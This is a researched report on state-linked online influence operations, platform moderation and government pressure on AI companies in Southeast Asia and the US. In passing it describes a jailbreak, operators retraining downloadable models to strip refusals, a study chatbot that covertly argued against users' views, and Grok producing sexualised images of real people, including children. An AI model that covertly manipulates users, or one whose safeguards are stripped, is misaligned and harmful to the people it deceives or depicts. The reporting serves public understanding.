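Real influencers seem to have been more useful to China than ChatGPT. PCIJ found that 107 accounts with nearly three million combined followers shared one of the Chinese embassy's attacks on PCIJ within two hours in February 2026. AI played only a small visible part, generating portraits for some of the suspicious accounts that joined in.

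OpenAI's June 2025 and February 2026 case collections contain no case study on politics in Indonesia or Myanmar. This is only weak evidence that paid influence operations there don't use AI, because OpenAI can find only people who use its products and chooses which cases to publish.

Prabowo Subianto, a former general, won Indonesia's presidency in 2024 after a campaign that openly used the same kind of imagery, presenting him as "gemoy", or cuddly. Allauigan (2026), in *‘Babification, tribute art’*, sees this strategy in nearly 130 AI images and videos of the Dutertes as toddlers.

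The one Indonesian case in OpenAI's February 2026 report is a romance scam that very probably operated from Cambodia. The scammers bought social media advertisements aimed at men interested in golf and yachts. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. People using ChatGPT and automated software then continued the conversation on Telegram and pressed the men for larger and larger payments. The scammers' records suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

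The scammers used AI to hold conversations with their targets, which High Five did not do. A political firm could try the same if it could get voters to reply.

### How persuasive a conversation with AI is

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI model or a human, and then rate it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

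The AI models seem to have won by supplying more material. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the models write short messages at human speed, the models only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

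In another of the experiments, people received £1 and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI raised it by 21 pence.

The effect on opinions faded, however. Among people who answered a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

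People in these experiments discussed politics because they were paid to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

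The covert arguments moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The margin of error around the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on that question could be zero. A more sensitive three-question scale showed a small effect.

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. People with more openings weren't more persuaded, perhaps because a passing mention is a weak argument. The group also found its chatbot more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

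The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old when they measured the covert effect. Among people who'd had an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was about three times as large as in the whole group, but still less than a third of the open conversation's.

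Velez and colleagues tested what an AI company could do by secretly changing its own chatbot, but a firm like Comm&Sense can't change ChatGPT. The debating experiments are more relevant to such a firm, and suggest that High Five used its model badly, because a ten-word comment has no room for the facts that made AI persuasive. Accounts that argued at length might do better, but the experimental conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people will debate a stranger on Facebook for that long without being paid.

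### What an AI company can see

An AI company can see an operation's plans as well as its posts. Indonesian police had to search the home of Saracen's chairman to find one of his proposals, whereas Comm&Sense's staff typed their pitches into ChatGPT. In another case in OpenAI's June 2025 report, Chinese operators had ChatGPT draft a performance review describing how they had set up their operation, with dates, platforms and instructions for maintaining the accounts. OpenAI then found online activity that closely matched the review. In 2026 Chinese operators uploaded a report on how to avoid detection by social media platforms.

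An AI company doesn't see where its model's text ends up, so OpenAI has to search online for matching comments. It can't delete them or look up who else logs in to the accounts that posted them. Facebook and TikTok can do both, but they don't see the pitch. AI companies and social media platforms therefore have good reason to share what they know. OpenAI uncovered one Russian operation in Africa after a lead from Meta, and Meta banned the Facebook pages involved. Similar cooperation might have exposed the accounts attributed to InfinitUs sooner than Reuters did.

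Plans and account behaviour matter more in such cases than the wording of each comment, because a safeguard model will classify praise for a president as harmless in any language. Refusal training has the same limit. OpenAI's models refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident but wrote thousands of comments for High Five.

### Downloadable models

A refusal or ban also achieves little if the operator can use a different model. In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help, and the refusal had delayed it by about two weeks at most.

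The user's other reports mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5, Chinese models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI could not confirm the experiments. An operator who runs a model locally has no account to ban, and the company that made the model can't read the prompts. The operator can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. High Five's comments didn't require the best model, so a marketing firm could probably have produced most of them with a local model.

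Not every operator switches. The Chinese groups that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 were still using ChatGPT, and OpenAI doesn't know why they preferred it to Chinese models. They may have wanted better English or less technical work. Comm&Sense repeatedly tried to return to ChatGPT, which suggests that it also thought access was worth some effort. It used the same accounts for ordinary marketing, and a firm's staff may use the tool they already have open.

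Operators who switch to models that nobody monitors disappear from OpenAI's reports. If OpenAI bans fewer influence operations, there may be fewer of them, or the careful ones may have switched, and outsiders can't tell which from the number of bans.

Operators need somewhere to post, whichever model they use. According to the Chinese user's own report, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, which probably hindered it more than ChatGPT's refusal did. Platforms don't always act that fast. The Influence Industry Project's *Influence Campaigns in the Philippines* (2025) found that Facebook's slow progress in catching coordinated accounts there had stalled, just as AI was making it easier to produce customised text and deepfakes.

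## Political influence over platform moderation

Some of the people who ran fake accounts in the Philippines and Indonesia worked for governments. Governments have ways to influence what a platform removes that private clients who hire trolls do not. A government can be a valued user or business partner, and it can make the law. The US government can also put pressure on Facebook as an American company. Much of the evidence shows that a government was in a position to influence Facebook, but there is less evidence that it changed a particular decision.

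### The Myanmar army's hidden pages

*Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook*, published in March 2024, is the most detailed study of a state's covert pages. It comes from the UN Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, which collects evidence for future trials. The Mechanism's investigators examined posts on 43 pages from July to December 2017, a period that includes the army's attacks on the Rohingya. They found 10,485 items of hate speech, according to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024).

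Six of the pages were connected to people and organisations that Facebook later banned over human rights abuses, and all but one of these were openly linked to the army. The other 37 had no visible link to the army, and some covered celebrity news and popular culture. Thirty of those 37 also carried hate speech.

The investigators linked the pages to one another by looking at who ran them. Pages that seemed unrelated often had the same creators, administrators or editors, and often posted from the same IP addresses (numbers that identify an internet connection), which the army also used. Identical material sometimes appeared on several pages within minutes. Shared administrators and IP addresses are stronger evidence of a link than identical material, because unrelated people may post the same picture.

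This is much better evidence than outsiders usually have about a troll farm. But the investigators looked only at pages that Facebook had already removed, so they could not say how many others the army had. The count comes to about 57 items a day, while Facebook acted on some 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar in one quarter of 2018. The army probably wrote only a small part of the hatred on Facebook, but the pages and accounts that Facebook removed in August 2018 had almost 12 million followers, according to Facebook (2018).

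The case reveals less about influence over Facebook's decisions. No one has shown that a general asked the company to leave these pages alone. The army escaped enforcement by hiding its involvement, as a commercial troll firm would. It still benefited from being part of the state, because it had nothing to fear from the police, unlike Saracen, and it had a large staff. About 700 people worked on the operation, according to a New York Times report cited by Modok in *Role of Social Media in Inciting the Genocidal Acts*.

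Facebook's first removal caught only a fraction of the Myanmar army's pages. In August 2018 it took down 46 pages for hiding their links to the army. In October it removed 13 more, including one called "Beauty and Classic", with information from The New York Times. In December it removed another 425.

### Why Facebook waited until August 2018 to ban the army chief

Myanmar's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, used Facebook openly, so poor detection cannot explain why he kept his account for a year after the mass killings. Facebook banned him and 19 other people and organisations on 27 August 2018, minutes after UN investigators accused the army of genocide. Frontier Myanmar's *Has Facebook censored Myanmar’s commander-in-chief?* infers from the timing that the company had prepared the ban in advance. It suggests that Facebook's lawyers feared prosecution for hosting incitement to genocide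 and that the company wanted to avoid more bad headlines. This is a plausible guess, but Facebook has not published its internal discussions.

A Facebook spokesperson told The Japan Times (2018) that the company had never before banned a country's military or political leaders. Free speech activists in Myanmar made the reasonable argument that the account should stay up because the public has a right to know what powerful people think. Frontier Myanmar answered that the army owned television stations and newspapers, so a Facebook ban would hardly silence it.

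In its announcement, Facebook cited UN findings that many of those it banned had committed or enabled serious abuses, and admitted it had been "too slow to act". It did not say which of its rules the general had broken. Jenny Domino, a human rights lawyer writing for Just Security (2021), points out that civilian officials stayed on Facebook although the UN investigators had found that they too spread hate speech about the Rohingya. Facebook also let the army as an institution stay. In June 2020 the army opened a new page, the "Tatmadaw True News Information Team", which later spread the false claims of election fraud that the army used to justify its coup.

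After the coup on 1 February 2021, Facebook took ten days to reduce the reach of army pages and 23 days to ban the army. It justified the ban partly by the army's history of severe abuses and repeated violations of Facebook's rules, though both reasons applied just as much in 2018.

A simpler explanation than army pressure is that Facebook was reluctant to act against people in power until a body with more authority had condemned them. This reluctance helped the army, and it would have helped any other powerful user. The evidence does not prove that the army put pressure on Facebook, and no known document records a threat or a favour. The company had no office in Myanmar for soldiers to raid, though the army could have blocked the site, as it did after the coup.

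### Facebook and the Duterte government

In the Philippines, Facebook worked more closely with the politicians whose supporters it had to moderate. Bloomberg reported in 2017 that the company had sent three employees to Manila in January 2016 to train presidential candidates and their staff. They taught Duterte's campaign how to set up a page, get it verified and attract followers. After he won, Facebook advised his government on using the site, as it does for governments elsewhere. In November 2017, it agreed to work with the government on a link for undersea internet cables.

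Facebook was slow to act against Duterte's supporters. In August 2016 Maria Ressa, the head of Rappler, showed Facebook employees evidence about 26 fake accounts that supported him and could reach about three million people. By her account, she got little response. Facebook's ties to Duterte gave it a reason to avoid a quarrel with him, but it offered its training to other candidates too, and it ignored warnings from Myanmar for years without any comparable partnership there. This suggests that its slowness came from a general weakness more than from favour to one president.

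Facebook's later actions are also evidence against political capture. Facebook linked the network it removed in March 2019 to Nic Gabunada, who had managed Duterte's social media campaign in 2016. In September 2020 it removed 57 Facebook accounts, 31 pages and 20 Instagram accounts that it connected to the Philippine military and police. These accounts and pages had posted attacks on communists, young activists and the opposition. Rappler and civil society groups had given Facebook some of the leads.

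Duterte responded on television within a week. He said he allowed Facebook to operate in the country in the hope that it would help the government, and asked what purpose it served if it would not. The military described one of the pages as the work of parents whose children had joined the communists, and wanted it restored. Duterte did not carry out his implied threat to stop Facebook from operating in the country.

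There is therefore good evidence of close ties but only weak evidence that they protected anyone, at least after 2018. A threat like Duterte's could still have had effects that outsiders can't see. For example, an employee might decide not to open an investigation because the last one angered the president, and that decision would produce no removal to count and usually no record that could leak.

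### Indonesia's removal rules

Indonesia's government can order Facebook to remove posts, so it does not need the company's goodwill. Its main instrument is Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020. ARTICLE 19, a free speech organisation that wants Indonesia to revoke the regulation, analyses it article by article in *Legal Analysis Indonesia Ministerial Regulation 5* (2021).

The regulation covers almost any online service that people in Indonesia can use, including foreign ones. Companies must register with the communications ministry, and foreign companies must also identify their head and report how many Indonesian users they have and how much business they do there. The ministry can block the services of companies that don't register. In July 2022 it blocked PayPal, Yahoo and the games shop Steam for a few days because they hadn't registered, and it has since blocked the chatbot Grok.

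Once a company has registered, the ministry can order it to remove a post within 24 hours, or within four hours in urgent cases. A company that refuses risks fines and eventually a block on its whole service. A registered company must also name a contact person in Indonesia, and ARTICLE 19 fears that the authorities could punish this person for the company's decisions.

The prohibited material includes anything that breaks any Indonesian law or "disturbs the community and public order". The ministry alone decides what that phrase means. Material that fits it also counts as urgent, along with terrorism and images of child sexual abuse, so the ministry can put a political post on the four-hour deadline by deciding that it disturbs the community and public order.

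A short deadline can be reasonable. A four-hour rule might have made Facebook act sooner during the Mandalay riots. But an emergency rule needs a way to reverse mistakes afterwards. The Jakarta Post's *Content moderation rule threatens freedom of speech* (2021) criticised Indonesia's regulation for having no appeal mechanism. The Global Network Initiative, a free expression and privacy alliance that includes Meta, also asked Indonesia to reconsider the regulation in *GNI Expresses Concerns About and Calls on Indonesia to Reconsider the ‘MR5’* (2021).

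In 2026 the ministry issued a further decision on four-hour removals. In *Aturan Takedown Konten 4 Jam Lewat Kepmen, Komdigi Buka Suara* (Hutasoit, 2026), its officials said that they first notify the platform, which has 12 hours to respond in urgent cases and 24 in others, and that people can object to removals they think were mistaken. They also said that the ministry concentrates on disinformation and hate speech, so criticism is not automatically a target. But its criteria also include causing fear, which an accurate report about a disaster could do, and trying to divide the nation.

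### How Indonesia has used the rules

Most of the posts that Meta restricts under Indonesian law concern gambling. Meta's *Indonesia* reports over 27 million restricted items for the second half of 2025, almost the entire worldwide total in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Meta's software hid nearly all of the Indonesian items automatically because the law required the company to look for gambling. The ministry's own reports led to only about 24,000 restrictions, for illegal gambling and the sale of regulated goods.

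The political cases are far fewer. The digital rights group SAFEnet and the media monitor Remotivi counted 127 restricted posts by 8 November 2026, according to *Monitoring figures on social media takedowns in Indonesia* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community. They linked 94 of these to requests from the ministry. The most common subjects were criticism of the president and criticism of officials or the government, with 32 posts each. Of the 127 posts, 56 were on X and 43 on Threads. Threads usually hid posts from people in Indonesia but left them visible elsewhere.

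Thirteen of the posts were about forest fires. Two on X criticised the president for being slow to put the fires out, and the users who posted them received notices saying that the ministry considered the posts unlawful. Another person got such a notice for a post mourning a fire at Way Kambas and the animals there. That post seems unlikely to contain disinformation or hate speech, though the summary does not reproduce its full text.

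People sent these cases to the groups voluntarily, so the 127 posts are not a representative sample. Government supporters whose posts disappeared might not have thought to complain to SAFEnet. Others may have been too frightened to report, and SAFEnet also recorded threats against people who posted about the fires. The ministry says it can't yet identify the 94 cases and has offered to compare records, which could let outsiders check the figure for the first time. Indonesia's Constitutional Court has ruled that the government must give notice before it blocks access to content, but by mid-November the ministry had not said when it would start giving notice.

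Meta has been open about why it obeys government requests to restrict content. Its *Content Restrictions*, a collection of case studies, describes an order from Vietnam's security ministry in August 2026 to limit the spread of posts about a traffic incident. Although the posts broke none of Meta's rules, Meta removed the topics from Threads' trending list "in order to keep the Threads service available in Vietnam". The same month, the ministry demanded restrictions on 100 pages and profiles, many of them critical of the government. Meta restricted 23 and took no action on the rest.

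This is the clearest evidence of political influence in any of these cases, because the company itself says the threat of a block changed its decision. It also shows that a platform can refuse most of what a government wants and stay online. Meta has not published a similar explanation for the Indonesian fire posts, but Indonesia can make the same threat.

The published numbers also leave out government requests to remove posts that Meta finds in breach of its own rules. Meta's *Content Restrictions Based on Local Law* counts only posts that broke a country's law but not Meta's own rules. If a ministry flags a post and Meta removes it under the Community Standards, the removal appears in the ordinary statistics, with no sign that a government asked for it. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta count these requests too. Meta has pointed to the reports it publishes under European law, but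 those are of little help to people in Indonesia.

### Whether pro-government buzzers escaped enforcement

Capture can also mean that a platform or the police leave the government's supporters alone. The Guardian's *‘I Felt Disgusted’* found that Indonesian buzzers had largely escaped a crackdown on false news, and that the government appeared to use them. One fake Twitter account that had campaigned for Jakarta's governor later regularly posted messages supporting President Joko Widodo.

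Sastramidjaja, Rasidi and Elsitra (2022) interviewed buzzers on both sides for *Peddling Secrecy in a Climate of Distrust* and found that they often accused opponents of spreading hoaxes and tagged police accounts in the hope of getting those opponents arrested. Pro-government buzzers frequently did this to an anonymous Twitter account that posted about corruption in the civil service. Twitter suspended the account more than 15 times. But many of the account's claims were impossible to verify, and the researchers don't show that the government asked for the suspensions. Twitter may just have reacted to a large number of complaints.

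Facebook did act against some supporters of President Widodo. When it removed accounts linked to Saracen in January 2019, it also removed the page of Permadi Arya, a well-known activist who backed Widodo. According to Sapiie, in *Jakarta media activist threatens to sue Facebook for shutting accounts*, Arya denied any connection with Saracen, which had attacked the president, and threatened to sue Facebook for one trillion rupiah. Later that year Facebook removed the InsightID network, which mostly took the government's side on West Papua.

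Showing favouritism would require comparing similar violations by the government's supporters and its critics, and counting how often each side lost its accounts. None of these sources includes such a comparison. The case that Indonesian authorities were lenient towards friendly buzzers is reasonable, but the case that Facebook was lenient towards them is much weaker.

Election officials also had few powers against buzzers of any kind. The head of Indonesia's election supervisory agency said in 2022 that the law only let the agency suspend accounts and take down posts. He doubted that anyone could expose the people behind the accounts.

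### Meta's change of January 2025

The United States government has more power over Meta than any other government, since it can investigate, sue or regulate the whole company. On 7 January 2025, 13 days before Donald Trump's inauguration, Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme, loosen its hate speech rules and narrow its automated scanning. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, defended free expression, which he said "can be messy", according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Perils of Loosening Hate Speech Protections* (2025).

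Removals then fell sharply. The table uses Meta's worldwide figures for Facebook, compiled by Human Rights Myanmar. The rows on removals after a user report are approximations calculated from the other rows.

| | Second half of 2024 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct: posts removed | 12.2 million | 2.5 million |
| Found before a user report | 95% | 66–74% |
| Removed after a user report | About 0.6 million | 0.7–0.9 million |
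| Violence and incitement: posts removed | 11.5 million | 1.4 million |
| Found before a user report | 98% | 71–81% |
| Removed after a user report | About 0.2 million | 0.3–0.4 million |

The whole decline in removals came from posts that Meta's software used to find by itself. Removals that followed a user report did not fall, and may have risen slightly. The decline matters most where people rarely report posts or get little response when they do, and both have been true of Myanmar. Human Rights Myanmar says its audit can't show that the change caused the failures it found there.

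Meta's main reason was that it had been removing too many harmless posts. This is a real problem, as the "kalar" removals in Myanmar showed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company cut its weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75 percent. But a company can also reduce its mistakes by removing fewer posts. If Meta removed 80 percent fewer posts and was equally accurate, it would make 80 percent fewer mistakes.

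Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) contained the first worldwide accuracy figures, eleven months after the change. Without an earlier figure, nobody outside Meta can tell how much accuracy improved. Fewer mistakes are unlikely to explain most of the fall in hate speech removals, because they could explain all of it only if about four in five of the old removals had been wrong. Some of the fall must come from the looser rules, which now permit posts that Meta used to delete.

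Meta also says that the prevalence of most kinds of violating material, meaning its share of views, has hardly changed. This is a better argument because it suggests that many of the posts Meta no longer removes had few viewers. But once the rules permit an insult, it no longer counts towards prevalence, however many people see it. A worldwide average would also hardly change if hate speech in Burmese doubled.

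The evidence that Meta made the change to please Trump is circumstantial. Trump wrote in 2024 that Mark Zuckerberg would spend the rest of his life in prison if he interfered in that year's election. On the day of the announcement, a reporter asked Trump whether Meta was responding to his threats, and he said "probably". Because Trump was taking credit for the decision, his answer is weak evidence of why Meta made it. Zuckerberg may well have wanted the change for years. In August 2024 he told Congress that the Biden administration had repeatedly pressed Meta to remove posts about Covid, including jokes, and that he regretted not objecting more openly.

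If both accounts are right, one administration pushed Meta to remove more content and the next encouraged it to remove less. Given the timing, American politics likely had some influence on the decision, but nobody has shown that Meta would have decided otherwise without it. The results of this pressure affect people in Myanmar, the Philippines and Indonesia, who can't vote in American elections.

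### When obeying a government is legitimate

A company that obeys an elected government may be respecting democracy. Filipinos elected Duterte, and Indonesia's parliament is entitled to ban gambling. If Meta ignored every law it disliked, a few managers in California would be overruling the voters of other countries. Some of the critics quoted above also want platforms to obey governments more when the order is to remove hate speech, so they can't consistently treat every government request as interference.

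Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Indonesia joined in 2006, a state may restrict speech if the restriction meets three requirements, according to ARTICLE 19. First, a law must define the restriction precisely enough for people to know what they may say. Second, the restriction must serve a legitimate aim, such as protecting public order or other people's rights. Third, it must be necessary for that aim and go no further than the aim requires. A ban on gambling advertisements could meet all three requirements, but a ban on whatever the ministry finds disturbing is too vague to meet the first.

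This test applies to laws, but political capture often happens in enforcement. A government can enforce a good law only against its critics, or persuade a platform to spare its allies without any law. To detect this, it helps to ask whether the platform would have made the same decision if the post had attacked the opposition instead of the government. It also helps to ask whether the person affected learns who requested the removal and can appeal to someone independent of that authority.

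| Case | Clear rule | Same treatment for both sides | Notice and independent appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling posts in Indonesia | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| Posts about forest fires in Indonesia | No | Doubtful | Some notices, no proven appeal |
| Ban on Myanmar's army chief | No | No, since civilian officials stayed | No appeal |
| Removal of the Philippine military and police network | Yes | Mostly, since Facebook removed other networks too | Unclear |

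The Indonesian fire posts look most like political capture. Facebook also handled Myanmar's army chief badly, although banning him was almost certainly right. Without a clear rule, Facebook could leave him on the platform for years and then ban him suddenly, and nobody could tell whether it would treat the next general the same way.

Meta's change of January 2025 is harder to judge by this test. The new rules are public and formally apply to everybody, but a company could still adopt a general rule mainly to please the government. It is more useful to ask what evidence the company had before making such a change. That evidence could include measurements of Meta's mistakes in each major language and estimates of what less scanning would do in countries at risk of violence. Human Rights Myanmar found no published information showing whether Meta had done this work for Myanmar.

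## Political influence over AI safeguards

Governments have begun to put the same kinds of pressure on AI companies as on social media platforms. In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked a chatbot until its owner promised better safeguards. Five months later, the US government made one company withdraw two models and persuaded another to limit the release of a third. Each time, the authorities cited safety or security, and the public could see the restrictions. A government or an owner could also change what a chatbot says about politics, which would be much harder to notice.

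### The Grok blocks

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and is free to use on X, Musk's social network. In 2025 xAI added an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult material. By early January 2026 users were using Grok to alter photos of real people so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Some of the images showed children.

Malaysia's communications regulator sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January, demanding safeguards to prevent Grok from producing explicit images. X replied on 7 and 9 January. The regulator found that the replies "relied primarily on user-initiated reporting mechanisms" and did not address the risks in Grok's design, according to Free Malaysia Today's *MCMC bars access to Elon Musk's Grok over explicit images* (2026). The communications minister called the replies pro forma, Bernama (2026) reported.

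A user report can get an image removed from X, but by then Grok has made it and other people may have saved it. Facebook relied on user reports in Myanmar too, but xAI had less excuse because it controlled the model that produced the images and could have made it refuse.

That week xAI limited image generation to paying users, which critics said didn't fully solve the problem. On 10 January Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Alexander Sabar, an official at its communications ministry, said initial findings showed that Grok had no effective safeguards against users making pornography from photos of real Indonesians. Malaysia blocked Grok a day later. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reports that xAI answered The Associated Press's request for comment with an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

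| Country | Blocked Grok | Restored access | What officials said about checking the new safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | About 1 February | They would test them continuously |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | X had confirmed them at a meeting |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | They had checked them and were satisfied |

*Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (Carmona, 2026) reports that X, in a letter to the Indonesian ministry, promised stronger technical protections, limits on some features, better enforcement of its own rules and an incident response procedure. xAI told the Philippines that it would modify Grok for the local market and exclude all pornography, according to *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (AFP, 2026). Malaysia got a vaguer promise of additional safety measures.

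As far as the public can tell, the checks on Grok's safeguards were limited. SoyaCincau reported that Malaysia lifted its block based on X's explanations and "initial confirmations". ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) quotes a Philippine official who said his agency had checked the safeguards but did not say how. Indonesia promised continuous testing but does not appear to have published any results.

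The ministry could have tested Grok's safeguards without much difficulty by asking it, in Indonesian, Javanese and English, to undress photos of a hundred consenting adult volunteers, and then published how often it complied. Testing in several languages matters because refusal training carries over less well to languages with little text online.

### How well the blocks worked

The blocks left gaps in protection. Malaysia restricted Grok but not the rest of X, so people there could still see images that users in other countries had made. People can also get around a national block by disguising their location. Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano, a researcher in Singapore, warns that separate national bans may push users towards such workarounds or less regulated tools. None of the three governments seems to have published a count of these images before and after its block, so it is unclear how many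 the blocks prevented.

The blocks on Grok may have done more by putting pressure on X. X updated its rules for creating images in January and wrote to the Indonesian ministry after the block there. But Britain's media regulator was also investigating X and could fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. The European Union, France and India were looking into Grok too. The blocks probably helped bring about X's promises to individual countries, but X might have made the general changes to Grok without them.

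Even so, the response was much faster than Facebook's in Myanmar. Malaysia ended its block 20 days after its first notice, while Facebook took more than five years after first talking with the activists to hire large numbers of Burmese speakers.

This does not mean that AI companies listen better than social media companies did. The governments of Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines wanted to protect the victims, whereas Myanmar's army was running hateful pages. xAI could also recognise sexualised photos without translation, and it could restrict a single feature instead of recruiting staff. None of this would help if a chatbot readily wrote abuse about the Rohingya in Burmese, because Myanmar's rulers would have little reason to block it and few people elsewhere could read the abuse.

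### Whether governments could use blocks against critics

The three governments acted quickly because they already had the tools. Trajano (2026) notes in *Grok* that they had previously blocked pornography, gambling and sales of illegal goods. Malaysia based its order on a 1998 communications law, according to Digital Policy Alert. A government can use the same tools against anything it declares illegal.

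X's promise to Indonesia also covers more than sexual images. The company promised to comply with Indonesian law, which lets the ministry order the removal of anything it thinks disturbs public order. Sabar said the ministry could cut Grok off again if it found further violations. If the ministry told xAI to stop Grok from criticising the president, xAI would face the same threat as in January.

There is no public sign that this has happened. Trajano argues that the governments acted to protect safety and rights, not to enforce religious morality. The harm was real, and many democracies also objected to it. All three countries restored access after promises about images, and no demands about political answers were reported.

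Later in 2026, people on X received notices for criticising Indonesia's president over forest fires. This is the main evidence on the other side, because it shows that the ministry was willing to act against at least some critics on the same platform. But those people knew that something had happened to their posts. If Grok's answers about forest fires became vaguer, its users would get no notice, and many would assume that it lacked information about the fires.

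### The export-control order against Anthropic

Most leading AI companies are American, so Washington has more power over them than Jakarta or Manila does. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. A clause in the order rules out using the section on this framework to create a mandatory licence for new models.

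Ten days later the government used a different power, export controls, which limit what American companies may supply to foreigners. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company's most capable models. Because the order applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, the company switched both models off for everyone.

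In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter included no specific details of the security concern. The company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found the method, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said the method essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it saw had turned up only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

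This is Anthropic's account, and the company wanted its product back. The government may also have known more than it told Anthropic. But if the account is right, the government applied a standard that hardly any model could meet, since nobody has yet built safeguards that stop every jailbreak.

The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos, then lifted the controls. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic said it would give federal authorities early access to future models and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score how serious a jailbreak is (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A common score could give companies and governments an agreed basis for deciding when a weakness justifies withdrawing a model.

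Bove also reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Lutnick may have meant only that hostile hackers couldn't use the model, but the word is broad enough that it could also cover the model's answers about the government.

### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were still restricted, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not to start with only about 20 partners or to need government approval for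 each customer.

OpenAI complied on 26 June, but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". It said the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, but the government had just forced Anthropic to switch off two models, so the threat was obvious. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, therefore calls the arrangement "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion.

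It is less clear whether this was political capture. Anthropic had been in dispute with the administration for months. The Department of Defense had declared the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The company had also reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. An official who wanted to punish Anthropic could have used the jailbreak as an excuse.

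But the government also restricted OpenAI two weeks after it restricted Anthropic, though OpenAI had agreed months earlier to work with the military on classified systems. The government would have been unlikely to limit Anthropic's main rival if its aim had been to hurt Anthropic. Mythos' hacking ability was also a reasonable concern. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

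Anthropic fared worse than OpenAI because it lost products that people were already using, while OpenAI had to wait 12 days for permission to launch widely. The difference could reflect a grudge, or just that Anthropic had already released its models when the government became worried.

### The unpublished framework

Publishing the government's rules would make it easier to judge whether it treats companies equally. The administration finished its framework around 1 August and kept it secret. A month later, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. The group also wants to know which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

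The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records include the seven-page framework for reviewing AI models before release and 28 messages to AI companies that identify the trusted partners allowed to use a model early.

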